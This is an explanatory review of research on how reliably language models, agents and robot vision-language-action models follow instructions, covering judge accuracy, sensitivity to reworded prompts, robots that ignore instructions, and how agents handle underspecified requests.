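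### How often judging models err

LIFT-Bench depends on its judging model, so Goldstein and colleagues compared the model's verdicts with people's on 305 cases. People found that the response failed the criterion in 78 of them. The judge passed 45 of these 78 when it was shown only the relevant section, and 68 when it had to read the whole request and response. The sample was not random, so the error rate on the full benchmark may be different.

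In *IF-RewardBench*, Wen, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested judges more broadly. They collected several responses to each of 842 instructions, had people label whether each response met each constraint, and had 22 judging models assess the same responses. They measured how well each judge's ranking matched the human labels, using a correlation that is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for random guessing.

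The best judge, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 0.609, compared with 0.755 for a separate group of people. If there were no ties, these scores would mean the judge ordered about 80% of pairs correctly and the people about 88%. Models trained specifically to score responses all scored below 0.2. The newest judges in the study date from late 2025, so current models may do better.

Judges were much better at recognising that a response met a constraint than at catching violations. They judged numbers and format fairly well but did poorly on style and on whether a response suited the situation, which programs can't check either. They were also worse at ranking responses from stronger models, probably because the differences were smaller. Breaking the request into a checklist helped. Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.572 when it judged each constraint separately and 0.513 when it compared whole responses.

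These figures may even overstate how well the judges perform. Wen and colleagues kept only the comparisons that both human checkers accepted, about 71% of the total, so the test leaves out many cases that people find doubtful.

### Why checkable tests are still useful

Pyatkin and colleagues acknowledge that many of the constraints people use are hard to check, and that their own can seem contrived. Few users, for example, need a text in which every word has a prime number of letters. A model could follow all 58 types of constraint and still fail at things that are harder to check, such as writing an invitation that doesn't offend the guests.

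Odd constraints are useful for testing generalisation because a model is unlikely to have seen many examples of them in ordinary text. Following such a constraint is therefore better evidence that the model worked out what it required, at least until developers start training on it.

A program's verdict is also easy to verify. If a program counts four sentences in a response that should have three, anyone can recount them, whereas a dispute over a judging model's verdict on tone may have no clear answer. Programs don't become less accurate as models improve, while Wen and colleagues' results suggest that judges have more trouble with better responses.

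Some checkable constraints matter a great deal to agents because their output often goes straight into other software. One IFBench prompt asks for seven rows of comma-separated data under five named columns. If an agent adds a friendly sentence at the top, a person will ignore it, but a program importing the file may reject the file or put the sentence in the first row.

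## Testing agents on reworded instructions

IFEval and IFBench present each request in one fixed wording, so passing a task doesn't show that a model can handle the same request worded differently. For example, a model might pass 90 of 100 tasks, then pass 90 again after the tester rewords every request, but fail a different ten. Its average would be the same, but it would have passed only 80 tasks in both wordings.

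Testing agents with one prompt per task can give a fair estimate of average success but still overstate reliability, because users need an agent to complete a task however they word the request. The estimated average will also be too high if developers have trained on the test's wording, as many seem to have done with IFEval.

### Early findings on format and phrasing

Some of the largest effects came from changes that would hardly matter to a human reader. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) varied only the format of prompts, such as capital letters, spacing and the symbols between parts. This changed the accuracy of Meta's LLaMA-2-13B by up to 76 points. Models remained sensitive to format even when they were larger, had more worked examples or were instruction-tuned. How well a format worked for one model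 also did not reliably predict how well it worked for another, so comparing models in a single format can favour one by accident.

*State of What Art?* (Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) tested models on paraphrased instructions. According to the review *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026), the evaluation covered 20 models, 39 tasks and more than 6.5 million test instances, and paraphrasing changed both the models' scores and their ranking. The review also describes a 2024 study by Cao and colleagues in which Llama-2-70B-chat scored 9.38% with its worst prompts and about 45 percentage points more with its best.

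### Measurements on newer models

These early models are now far behind the best ones. To test whether the problem persists, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, altered the questions in established benchmarks without changing the correct answers. For each kind of alteration, they measured how far scores fell from the original questions to the version that lowered them most, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks.

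Typos and other word-level errors lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by 6.5 points and GPT-5's by 9.3. Paraphrases lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by only 0.4 points, but GPT-5's by 5.7. The researchers ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, so it might do better in normal use. Among six open-weight models, a single alteration changed the ranking in 63% of cases.

The paraphrases may have been too easy because GPT-4o wrote them. Romanou and colleagues point out that a language model may standardise the wording and so make a question easier for another model. People's own wording is probably less uniform.

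Romanou and colleagues also calculated how much of the variation in a model's results comes from the questions and how much from the wording. If a model answers question *i* correctly in a share *p*<sub>*i*</sub> of its versions, then

total variance = variance of *p*<sub>*i*</sub> across questions + average of *p*<sub>*i*</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>*i*</sub>)

Two models can both average 50% for different reasons. If one model answers half of the questions correctly in every version and the other half in none, all of its variance comes from the questions. If a second model answers every question correctly in half of its versions, all of its variance comes from the wording. In Brittlebench, wording accounted for roughly half of the variance in most open-weight models and more than a quarter in the commercial ones. These shares are upper limits, because Brittlebench ran each prompt once and could not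 separate the effect of wording from random variation between runs.

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, as agents that search the web, handle files and serve airline customers. They reworded each task in five ways and divided each agent's accuracy on the reworded versions by its accuracy on the original. Sensitivity to rewording varied substantially between models, and the newest ones generally showed modest improvements. Most agents coped well when a software tool failed, but many still did worse when a request was reworded.

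*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) tested rewordings of prompts in which a model must decide whether to attend first to a living subject or to an object. A language model rewrote 285 of the prompts, and the researchers kept the 262 rewrites that two judging models both accepted. They found no statistically reliable change in how often four models put the living subject first, though the paper cautions that other rewordings could still have an effect.

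Average accuracy can also stay stable while individual results change. In *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (2026), researchers rewrote IFEval's prompts to separate the task from the constraints, and a model's accuracy fell from 74.4% to 73.5%, a net loss of about five prompts out of 541. This could mean that five prompts newly failed, or that 55 newly failed and 50 newly passed. Testers need to compare the results for each prompt to find out which happened.

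### Ten cousin prompts for each case

Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, built IFEval++ to test models on reworded instructions. They began with a small experiment on 48 IFEval prompts that set a length. They asked a small model, Qwen3-8B, for at least, at most or around a given number of words, and varied the number from 50 to 800 in steps of ten. Changing "at most 600" to "at most 610" made many cases fail.

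The full benchmark contains all 541 IFEval prompts, each with nine variants. Dong and colleagues call these variants cousin prompts because they express very similar intents with small differences in wording or detail. For each original prompt, a language model wrote three variants of each kind below. The examples all start from a request for a blog post of at least 400 words about sleeping well.

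- **Rephrasing** changes only the words. The request becomes one for "a blog-style article" on the best strategies for a good night's sleep, still with at least 400 words.
- **Distractor addition** adds a compatible constraint, such as plain text with a blank line between paragraphs. The score ignores this constraint and depends only on the original ones.
- **Reconfiguration** changes the constraint or the task. For example, the post might now have to be around 450 words. If a constraint has no adjustable setting, as with a required file format, the task changes instead.

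Automatically written variants can be faulty, so another language model, GPT-5-mini, checked each one. Its prompt included the code that would later score the responses, so it could catch variants that asked for one thing when the code tested another. Dong and colleagues tried this checker on 3,000 variants with deliberate errors, and it caught all but three, though accidental errors may be harder to catch.

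While checking, the researchers also found faults in IFEval itself. One prompt required the model to repeat a passage containing commas without using any commas. Another required the letter "o" at least six times, but the scoring code accepted only responses with fewer than six. The researchers corrected these faults before testing any models.

They score each case with a measure called reliable@*k*:

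reliable@*k* = 1 if the model passes all *k* prompts, and 0 otherwise

The benchmark score is the average over the 541 cases. With *k* = 1, it is ordinary accuracy on the original prompts. IFEval++ uses *k* = 10, so a model that passes nine of the ten cousin prompts scores zero for that case.

A tester could instead give a model the same prompt ten times and require it to pass every time. This measures how much its responses vary by chance, since language models usually choose each token partly at random. Dong and colleagues tried both methods on four models. Llama-3.3-70B passed all ten repeats in 85.6% of cases but all ten cousins in 71.0%. For Qwen2.5-7B, the figures were 53.0% and 34.8%. The models always chose the most probable token when answering the cousins, so chance contributed little to those failures.

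### Results on 46 models

Dong and colleagues tested 20 proprietary and 26 open models, all from 2025 or earlier. The next table gives scores for four of them. Each middle column combines the original prompt with three variants of one kind.

| Model | Original only | With rephrasings | With distractors | With reconfigurations | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.9% | 90.4% | 86.5% | 88.7% | 78.4% |
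| Llama-3.3-70B | 92.1% | 88.9% | 80.0% | 80.6% | 71.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 61.6% | 48.4% | 41.0% | 37.8% | 27.9% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 58.0% | 41.4% | 33.3% | 34.2% | 22.2% |

GPT-5 did best, though its score fell from 95.9% to 78.4%, a relative drop of 18.3%. Qwen3-0.6B had the largest relative drop, at 61.8%.

Wording explains only part of this. Rephrasing alone lowered GPT-5's score by 5.5 points and Llama-3.3-70B's by 3.2, whereas distractors lowered them by 9.4 and 12.1. A distractor gives the model one more thing to do, and a reconfigured constraint can be harder than the original. For example, changing "at least 400 words" to "around 450" rules out much longer posts, so a model may fail the new request even if it understood both.

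Changing the context can also affect scores. Dong and colleagues added descriptions of the user, such as a finance manager interested in accounting methods, to the instructions a model receives before a conversation. Some descriptions lowered scores on the ten cousins by up to 8.2%. Telling the model that it was highly skilled at following instructions did not help. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026) reports larger effects on newer models. Adding a persona lowered scores on IFEval's checks by 17 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 20 for GPT-5.4 and 29 for Gemini 3 Flash.

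### Where the failures gather

Any model that sometimes fails will do worse when it has to pass ten prompts in a row, so the fall needs a baseline. Suppose that GPT-5 had a 95.9% chance of passing each prompt, and that each result was independent of the others. It would pass all ten in

0.959<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.66

or about 66% of cases. In fact it did so in about 78%, which suggests that its failures gather in certain cases instead of spreading evenly. The cousins are probably harder on average than the originals, which would bring the expected figure below 66% and strengthen the conclusion. If the failures had gathered completely, so that GPT-5 failed every cousin in some cases and none in the rest, it would have scored about 96%.

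By the same calculation, Qwen3-0.6B would score 0.58<sup>10</sup>, or about 0.4%, if its failures were independent, but it scored 22.2%. Much of its large relative fall comes from failing often in the first place, so the fall does not show that the model is unusually sensitive to small changes.

Failures cluster partly because some types of constraint are harder than others. GPT-5 passed 99.5% of prompts that required a title in a certain format, and all ten cousins in 97.3% of those cases. When the whole answer had to be in capital letters, it passed 80.4% of prompts but all ten cousins in only 44% of cases. If failures were independent, it would have passed all ten in about 11% of cases, so failures also cluster within this type. Developers can more easily find a weakness and warn users about it when it is concentrated in a few kinds of request.

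A model's rank can also depend on whether models are compared by average success or by the number of tasks on which they are fully reliable, meaning they pass every wording. This is because failures can be concentrated in a few tasks or spread across many. For example, two models might be tested on ten tasks with ten wordings each. If one fails every wording of two tasks and passes everything else, it averages 80% and is fully reliable on eight tasks. If the other fails one wording of each task, it averages 90% but is fully reliable on none.

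Real differences are less extreme. On IFEval's original prompts, Qwen3-8B scored 87.6% and Google's Gemma-3-27B scored 84.3%. When the models had to pass all ten cousins of each prompt, Gemma led 61.6% to 58.8% and rose from 17th to 7th among the open models. That lead is about 15 cases out of 541, so a different set of cousins might have reversed it.

### Which score answers which question

To measure robustness, Mizrahi and colleagues recommend averaging a model's scores over a large collection of prompts. To choose a model for a particular product, they recommend comparing models using each one's best prompt, since the developer can find that prompt and keep using it. According to Romanou and colleagues, Cao and colleagues prefer the worst score across equivalent prompts because it gives a lower limit on a model's performance.

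| Score | Calculation | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Average | Mean result over all wordings | How likely is my next request to work? |
| Best prompt | Result with the most successful wording | How well can this work if I settle on a good prompt? |
| Worst case | Lowest result for each task, then the mean | How bad could it be if I word my request unluckily? |
| All-pass | Share of tasks that pass in every wording | How many tasks can everyone in my office ask for in their own words? |

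The worst-case and all-pass scores are the same when every result is either a pass or a fail, but they differ when results are graded. If three wordings of a request produce letters that score 9, 8 and 3 out of 10, the worst-case score is 3, while the all-pass result depends on the pass mark the tester sets.

Average performance across wordings may be enough for someone who uses an agent to draft emails, because they can reword the request if the draft is poor. Someone who lets an agent delete files has more reason to care about the worst case. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026) notes that the worst prompts are often unpredictable, so users can't easily avoid them.

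All-pass scores are comparable only if they use the same number of prompts per case, because adding a wording can lower the score but never raise it. When Dong and colleagues used only rephrasings, scores kept falling until there were about 16 per case. Qwen3-8B and GPT-4.1-mini scored similarly with a few wordings, but GPT-4.1-mini did better than Qwen3-8B as more were added. Results also depend on how testers make the rewordings. In robotics, *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) found that two tests of rewording gave conflicting results.

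### Making models more reliable

If a developer could predict which wordings will fail, the agent could rewrite those requests before acting on them. Dong and colleagues tested three ways of predicting failure on two small models. They scored each by the chance that it would rank a random success above a random failure, so guessing scores 0.5. The models' stated confidence scored 0.55 and 0.52, and a measure of how predictable they found the prompt's text did no better. A simple classifier using the models' internal activity scored about 0.76 on both, but it requires access to the models' internals, and the researchers still consider it far from reliable.

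Training on cousin prompts also helped. Qwen2.5-7B passed all ten cousins in 34.8% of cases before training and more than 45% after 200 steps, while the same amount of training on Alpaca's general instructions made it slightly worse. But the training prompts were variants of the same 541 IFEval prompts as the test, and the researchers removed only exact duplicates. The gain therefore shows that a model can learn to handle more versions of familiar requests, but leaves open whether it became more reliable on new ones.

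Reasoning more before answering usually made models more reliable, especially GPT-5-mini, but it made Qwen3-32B less reliable. Romanou and colleagues found a smaller benefit on benchmark questions. Step-by-step reasoning helped Claude Opus 4.5 give more correct answers, but it reduced the average loss from word-level errors only from 2.79 to 2.38 points.

The most effective remedy was to generate several responses and reject the failures. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of passing each prompt, and every attempt is independent. With one attempt per prompt, it passes all ten cousin prompts about 11% of the time (0.8<sup>10</sup>). With three attempts, it has a 0.8% chance of failing all three on a given prompt (0.2<sup>3</sup>), so it produces at least one passing response for every cousin prompt about 92% of the time (0.992<sup>10</sup>).

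In Dong and colleagues' experiment, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B scored higher with three attempts than Llama-3.3-70B did with one (71.0%). The gains levelled off at about 12 attempts, probably because the models could not follow some prompts in any number of attempts.

This method requires a selector that can recognise a good response. The experiment in effect had a perfect one, because it counted a prompt as passed if any attempt met the constraints. A perfect selector is realistic when the constraint is a word limit, but much less so when it is a warm tone.

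Agents also can't always undo a failed attempt. An agent can't delete three different sets of photographs and keep the best result, as it could with three drafts of an invitation. It could instead draft three plans and check them before acting on one. A program could confirm that a plan keeps every file's original name, but not that it deletes only the pictures the owner would be happy to lose.

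## Robots and simulated agents that act on instructions

Robots learn from much less varied language than language models do. *LangGap* (Hou and Zhao, 2026) cites an audit that found that fewer than 2% of the instructions in datasets for vision-language-action models (VLAs) are linguistically unique. A robot trained on such data may fail because it does not recognise a new phrasing, or because it has learned to act on what it sees and ignore the instruction.

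### From template commands to people's own words

Hill, Mokrá and colleagues at DeepMind described an early attempt to cope with people's wording in *Human Instruction-Following with Deep Reinforcement Learning via Transfer-Learning from Text* (2020). They trained agents in a simulated 3D room with commands that a program generated from templates. In one task, the agent had to find and lift one of two objects ("Find a pillow"). In the other, it had to put one of three objects on a bed or a tray ("Put a mug on the tray").

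The researchers then asked people to name the objects and give the instructions in their own words. For the finding task, the templates used 82 different words, while people used 557. For the putting task, the templates used 19 and people used 180. One person phrased the mug command as "Keep the cup in atub".

The agent could not learn all these words from the templates, so Hill and colleagues gave it BERT, a language model that Google had already trained on ordinary text. They froze BERT's weights because further training on so few templates would have overfitted it. The agent learned only how to act on BERT's representation of each command.

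They also added typing noise to the training commands by replacing each character, with 1% probability, with a neighbouring one on the keyboard. The table shows success rates for some of the agents.

| | Putting, template commands | Putting, people's instructions | Finding, people's instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pretrained language model | 99% | 36% | 61% |
| BERT, simplest version | 99% | 49% | 76% |
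| BERT with a layer linking words to the image | 99% | 43% | 67% |
| The same with typing noise | 98% | 70% | 73% |
| People | – | 69% | 75% |
| Random choice | 17% | 17% | 50% |

All the agents had nearly mastered the template commands for putting, so a test on those commands alone would have missed the large differences between the agents. Training with typing noise raised one agent's success on people's putting instructions from 43% to 70%. It also raised success from 47% to 70% when the researchers replaced both nouns with correctly spelled synonyms, so it did more than teach the agent to correct typos. It probably made the agent less dependent on the exact form of the templates.

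Five new people tried to follow the same kind of instructions in the same room, and the best agents did about as well as they did. Hill and colleagues conclude that these agents were close to the highest possible score, because some instructions were ambiguous or named the wrong object. The human scores are rough estimates, since they come from only five people and a small number of episodes. Although the wording was new, the tasks were still only finding and putting.

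### When one word changes the result

Watts and Cui (2026), in *Rephrase Before You Act*, found that VLAs often fail to cope with everyday synonyms, even though they build on models already trained on large collections of images and text. In simulation, π0.5 succeeded 100% of the time when told to "switch on the stove" and 2% of the time when told to "switch on the hot plate".

Some word choices lowered success in both models tested. Saying "dish" instead of "plate" lowered it by 56 points for π0.5 and by 19 for its predecessor, π0. Other effects depended on the task. Calling an eggplant purple raised π0's success from 8% to 69% in one task but lowered it by 30 points in another. Changing "Pepsi" to "pepsi" added 44 points. Users could hardly guess which words to choose. The stove task would count as a failure under any metric that requires every wording to work, such as reliable@*k*.

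Watts and Cui looked for such effects by comparing many pairs of phrasings, without correcting for the number of comparisons. They note that about 21 of the 426 pairs they tried on π0.5 would look significant by chance alone. A difference of 100% against 2%, with 50 attempts at each phrasing, is far too large to be due to chance. Smaller differences are less certain, and each would need a fresh test.

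In tasks from π0.5's final stage of training, 44% of pairs differed significantly. In other tasks, 5% did, which is close to what chance would produce.

The study also measured how much better a robot could do with ideal wording. A language model proposed 16 phrasings of each task, was given the success rate of each, and proposed more, for three rounds in total. The study tested this with π0 on 12 tasks. In five of them, every noun in the standard instruction had appeared in the robot's training language, and in the other seven at least one had not. With the standard instructions, the robot did 21 points better on the five tasks with familiar nouns, but the gap shrank to 3 points when it received the best phrasing for each task. The best phrasings kept their advantage on arrangements of objects that had not been used to choose them.

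Much of π0's apparent trouble with unfamiliar tasks therefore came from how the instructions were worded. A user could not easily find the better wording, though, because testing 48 phrasings 36 times each takes more than 1,700 simulated attempts per task.

Other VLAs have similar difficulty. LIBERO, a popular benchmark, contains 130 simulated tabletop tasks, and LIBERO-Para rewords the instructions for ten of them. *CoBoVLA* (2026) lists several models that succeed 97–99% of the time with the standard wording but only 46–76% with the paraphrases. Its own small model dropped less, from 91.4% to 81.1%. In *IndustrialVLA-Bench*, scores on LIBERO-Para ranged from 51% to 82%. The model that coped best with visual changes came only fourth, so developers can't assume that a robot that tolerates a new camera angle will also tolerate new phrasing.

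Small differences between models may be noise. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026) reports that two runs of the same model from the same 500 starting positions gave different results in 4% of episodes.

### Success without using the instruction

A robot whose success rate stays the same when its instruction is reworded may understand both versions, or it may be ignoring the instruction. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) demonstrated the second possibility in *LIBERO-PRO* by replacing "Pick up the salad dressing and place it in the basket" with "xxx" or a string of random letters. The robot made nearly the same movement as before and still went for the salad dressing. It grasped at the empty spot when they removed the bottle, and picked up a can of alphabet soup when they put that there instead.

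Zhou and colleagues conclude that the models were replaying memorised movements. LIBERO makes this easy because its standard test reuses the training tasks and barely moves the objects. Most layouts also have only one task, so the robot can work out what to do from the picture alone.

The random-letter test covered particular tasks, but Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, measured the effect across LIBERO by removing the instructions. Average success fell from 97.1% to 69.1% for the model OpenVLA-OFT, from 96.9% to 51.7% for π0.5, and from 94.2% to 18.5% for π0. On one group of tasks, OpenVLA-OFT scored 98.2% without instructions.

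The exception was LIBERO-Goal, a group of ten tasks that share one scene. Without instructions, OpenVLA-OFT scored 10.0% on these tasks and π0.5 scored 10.2%, about what a robot would get by doing the same task every time. LIBERO-Para takes its tasks from this group, so a model that scores 70% on LIBERO-Para must be using the instructions.

In less controlled settings, it can be hard to tell whether a robot is using the instruction. *CAST* (2025) describes robots that could follow "move between the rows of chairs" simply by avoiding collisions. They struggled when told to go to a particular object, because avoiding obstacles did not lead them there.

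### Changing the instruction but keeping the scene

A tester can check whether a robot uses its instruction by keeping the scene the same and asking for a different task. In LIBERO-CF, Fang and colleagues assigned 50 new, physically possible tasks to existing LIBERO scenes. Some involved objects that had previously been in the background. They recorded how often the robot completed the new task and how often it completed the one it had practised in that scene.

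In *Beyond Linear Decodability*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026) later ran the same test on three world action models, which predict how the scene will change as well as how the robot should move. These are the last three models in the table.

| Model | Did the instructed task | Did the practised task instead |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 0.4% | 78.6% |
| π0 | 9.6% | 45.0% |
| π0.5 | 13.2% | 60.9% |
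| OpenWAM | 5.1% | 80.9% |
| LingBot-VA | 12.3% | 48.1% |
| InternW0-Δ | 23.5% | 60.5% |

Difficulty alone would not explain why the robots so often did the practised task instead of the new one. As a check, Fang and colleagues also removed the practised object from some of the scenes while keeping the new instructions. Average success for the three VLAs rose from 20% to 40%, so the familiar object had been distracting the robots from tasks they could do. Some of the remaining failures probably happened because the new tasks were harder.

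LangGap shows which parts of an instruction robots neglect. Hou and Zhao wrote 59 new tasks for LIBERO scenes, changing the object, the destination, the description of where the object is, or the action. The model π0.5 succeeded 93.8% of the time on the original tasks but only 21.4% on the new ones. Its success rate was 29.3% when the object changed and 11.0% when the spatial description changed. When only the destination changed, as from "place on plate" to "place on stove", it failed all 260 attempts.

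Success with changed objects ranged from 0% to 80% across tasks. Hou and Zhao suggest that the robot did well when a new instruction happened to resemble one from training. If so, some of the 21.4% may not show that the robot understood the new request.

### Where the instruction gets lost

When a robot fails on a reworded instruction, it may have failed to identify the task, or it may have identified the task but carried it out badly. *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models* investigated these two possibilities with VLA-Adapter, a model in which one component processes the instruction and the image and another turns the result into movement.

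The researchers ran the model twice from the same starting position, once with the standard instruction and once with a paraphrase. In the second run, just before the last stage of the action component, they replaced the language component's output with the output from the first run. The success rate rose from 60% to 96%.

They conclude that the language component's output still contains the task information but the action component mishandles it. The swap alone doesn't prove this, because it brings in a correct signal from another run. A second experiment is more convincing because it only removes part of the existing signal. The researchers used eight tasks to estimate how rewording typically shifts the language component's output, then removed that shift on two other tasks. Success rose from 55% to 90% over 20 episodes. Removing random parts of the signal left the robot's movements about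 as far from the correct ones as before. The task information must therefore have been present, mixed with an effect of the wording that the action component failed to filter out.

This explanation may fit other VLAs less well. In VLA-Adapter, replacing the output at that one point removed 96.8% of the difference between the two runs' movements. The best single replacement removed 31.3% in π0.5 and 10.5% in SmolVLA, where information about the task is spread over many layers.

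Ji and colleagues found a related problem in robots that ignore new instructions. Their models represented the requested object internally, but a stronger signal favoured the object the robot had practised with. To separate the two, the researchers showed a model the same scene with two instructions, one for object A and one for object B. Let Δ<sub>A</sub> be the difference between the model's representations of the two objects (A minus B) when the instruction names A, and Δ<sub>B</sub> the same difference when it names B. Then

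*I* = (Δ<sub>A</sub> − Δ<sub>B</sub>) / 2

*U* = (Δ<sub>A</sub> + Δ<sub>B</sub>) / 2

*I* is the part that changes with the instruction, and *U* is the part that stays the same. The real quantities are long lists of numbers, but this example uses single numbers. Suppose a positive difference makes the robot choose A and a negative one makes it choose B. If Δ<sub>A</sub> is −6 and Δ<sub>B</sub> is −10, then *I* is 2 and *U* is −8. The instruction has some influence, but both differences are negative, so the robot chooses B under either instruction.

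If this account is right, strengthening *I* should make the robot follow its instructions. When the researchers strengthened *I* in OpenWAM without retraining it, success on picking tasks rose from 3.8% to 53.0%. Moving the habitual signal to the requested object worked almost as well (50.8%). Both interventions are diagnostic tools, because the researchers had to tell the model which part of the image contained the requested object.

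They then developed a training method that has a similar effect. While the robot model trains on its usual recordings, it also has to mark the requested object in the image, with several instructions for the same scene. This requires labelled images but no new demonstrations of movement. Success on LIBERO-CF rose from 5.1% to 65.1% for OpenWAM and from 23.5% to 74.6% for InternW0-Δ. On LangGap, InternW0-Δ's success rate rose from 37.5% to 71.4%.

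These scores come partly from scenes for which the models had seen labels. When Ji and colleagues withheld all labels for some scenes, InternW0-Δ scored 67.7% on those scenes in LIBERO-CF and 45.8% in LangGap. The method carries over to new scenes, but less well on LangGap. How well it carries over also depends on the model, as LingBot-VA scored only 29.8% on LIBERO-CF.

In a test on a real robot, the recordings showed it pressing only a red button. When told to press the green or blue one, OpenWAM and LingBot-VA failed every time and InternW0-Δ succeeded 40% of the time. After the extra training, all three succeeded in all ten trials.

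### Comparing the remedies

The simplest remedy for sensitivity to wording is to train on more phrasings. Watts and Cui tested a version of π0 that had been trained this way. The training had improved its success on naturally worded requests by a relative 20%, but its success still varied by 61 points depending on whether the request called the eggplant "purple".

Training on more phrasings of each instruction may not be enough to make a robot follow instructions, because it also needs examples where different instructions require different movements in the same scene. CAST added such examples by labelling existing recordings with alternative instructions and actions, and reports a 27% improvement in instruction following over a standard vision-language-action (VLA) model.

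This approach has had uneven results. Hou and Zhao raised π0.5's success on a single new task from 3.75% to 90%, which they attribute to memorisation. Training on five new tasks and one original task raised success on the new ones from 0% to 28%, but when the training included all 40 original tasks, success on the new ones reached only 4%. They trained on a single graphics card with a method that adjusts relatively few weights, so a larger effort might do better. Ji and colleagues used new demonstrations of this kind to raise OpenWAM's success on scenes outside the training set from 11% to 48%.

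Redesigning the model can help with paraphrases. In the VLA-Adapter study, researchers used a separate, frozen language model to process the instruction without the image, much as Hill and colleagues had used BERT, and retrained the action component. With only the standard wording in training, VLA-Adapter's score on LIBERO-Para rose from 46.8% to 70.9% and SmolVLA's from 4.5% to 49.1%. π0.5, which was already fairly robust, gained only two points. In a small trial on a real robot, with six tasks in one scene, the original VLA-Adapter always failed, while the redesigned one succeeded 50% of the time with standard instructions and 40% with paraphrases.

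Developers can also leave the robot's model unchanged and intervene during use. Fang and colleagues compute one movement with the instruction and one without it, then exaggerate the difference:

movement = *a*<sub>without</sub> + *ω* × (*a*<sub>with</sub> − *a*<sub>without</sub>)

Suppose the arm would move 10 cm to the left without an instruction and 6 cm to the left with one. The instruction shifts the movement 4 cm to the right. Setting *ω* to 1.5 multiplies this shift by 1.5, to 6 cm, so the arm moves 4 cm to the left. Setting *ω* too high makes the movements inaccurate. When a separately trained model supplied the movement without an instruction, this method raised π0.5's success rate on LIBERO-CF from 13.2% to 21.7%. The method can strengthen a robot's weak response to language but can't give it new skills.

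Watts and Cui instead rewrite the instruction before the robot moves. They scored 5,453 phrasings of 228 tasks that were not in the final test. For eight of these tasks, the score was the robot's success in simulation. For the rest, it was how closely the robot's predicted gripper movements matched an expert's, which is a rougher measure. They used Claude to turn these scores into 10 to 20 rules, such as keeping "plate" and never using "dish", or replacing "onto" with "on". When a new instruction arrives, a language model applies the rules once and passes the result to the robot.

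On the 12 held-out tasks, the rules improved π0's success by a relative 16 to 27%, depending on the source of the phrasings and which model applied the rules. The absolute gains were smaller because π0 often failed with or without the rules. On instructions written by people, its success rose from 23% to about 28%. Part of that gain came from rewriting the instructions at all. Rewriting them with the rules raised success by a relative 6 to 11% over rewriting them without the rules.

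A separate set of rules for π0.5 raised success from 93.6% to 97.8% on tasks from its final stage of training but made no difference on other tasks. On those, π0.5 had done about equally well with standard (52%), natural (50%) and deliberately convoluted (48%) phrasings. Watts and Cui suggest that the model attends to language only where training has taught it to. If so, better wording will help little on other tasks until the robot has had training that makes the instruction matter.

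All of the rewriting results come from simulation, and rewriting could introduce new errors in a real kitchen. A rule that changes "hot plate" to "stove" helps when the user could only mean the stove, but if the user owns both, the robot might put the pan on the wrong one.

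## Requests that leave information out: guessing, asking or stopping

Rewriting a request cannot help if the request lacks information the agent needs. Suppose a system administrator tells an agent to delete "the old logs" (files that record a computer's activity). The agent finds some logs from last year and others from a server the company retired last month. It can guess which ones the administrator means, ask, or stop without deleting anything.

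*Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) distinguishes underspecified requests from ambiguous ones. Ambiguity is a property of the wording, whereas underspecification depends partly on context. "The old logs" is ambiguous, but a request that uses it is well specified if the whole conversation has been about the retired server. "Book a flight to London", an example from *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026), is clearly worded but leaves out the budget, the departure time and whether a layover is acceptable. An agent with access to the user's calendar and the company's travel policy might be able to fill in all three.

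An agent can also get a fully specified request wrong. In an example from She et al., an agent told to request $30 from Daniel proposes to send him $30 instead. Asking the user a question would add nothing there. In another of their examples, the agent should ask, because the user tells it to "handle" a payment request, which could mean paying it, rejecting it or just reporting it.

### Why people leave things out

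In "Logic and Conversation" (1975), the philosopher Paul Grice gave an influential account of how people mean more than they say. He argued that speakers normally cooperate, and that listeners expect them to follow four maxims. The maxim of quantity is to give as much information as the listener needs and no more. Quality is to say only what you believe and have evidence for, relation is to be relevant, and manner is to be clear, brief and orderly.

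The maxim of quantity explains many omissions. If two administrators have spent the morning retiring a server, one can ask the other to "delete the old logs", since adding "from the server we retired this morning" would be tedious. Omissions can also be informative. A request to delete the logs from March suggests the logs from April should stay, because a cooperative speaker who wanted both gone would have mentioned both.

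To follow this maxim, speakers have to judge what the listener already knows, which is harder with an agent than with a colleague. An agent may have read every file on the system but not know what two people agreed in conversation. Users may also lack the time or expertise to specify everything, as *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out.

### Inferring the intent from the words

A listener can work backwards from the words by asking how likely someone with each possible intent would be to say them. Bayes' rule combines this with how common each intent is:

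*P*(intent | words) ∝ *P*(words | intent) × *P*(intent)

The bar means "given", and ∝ means "is proportional to". The last term is the prior probability, which is how likely the intent was before the user said anything.

Suppose that when administrators at this company want logs deleted, they mean the retired server's logs 75% of the time and last year's logs 25% of the time. Those who mean last year's logs say "delete the old logs" in 70% of cases. Those who mean the server's logs usually mention the server, and use these words in only 10% of cases. The two products are

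last year's logs: 0.7 × 0.25 = 0.175

the server's logs: 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.075

Dividing each by their sum, 0.25, gives probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. Last year's logs, at first the less likely reading, are now the more likely one because someone who meant the server would probably have said so.

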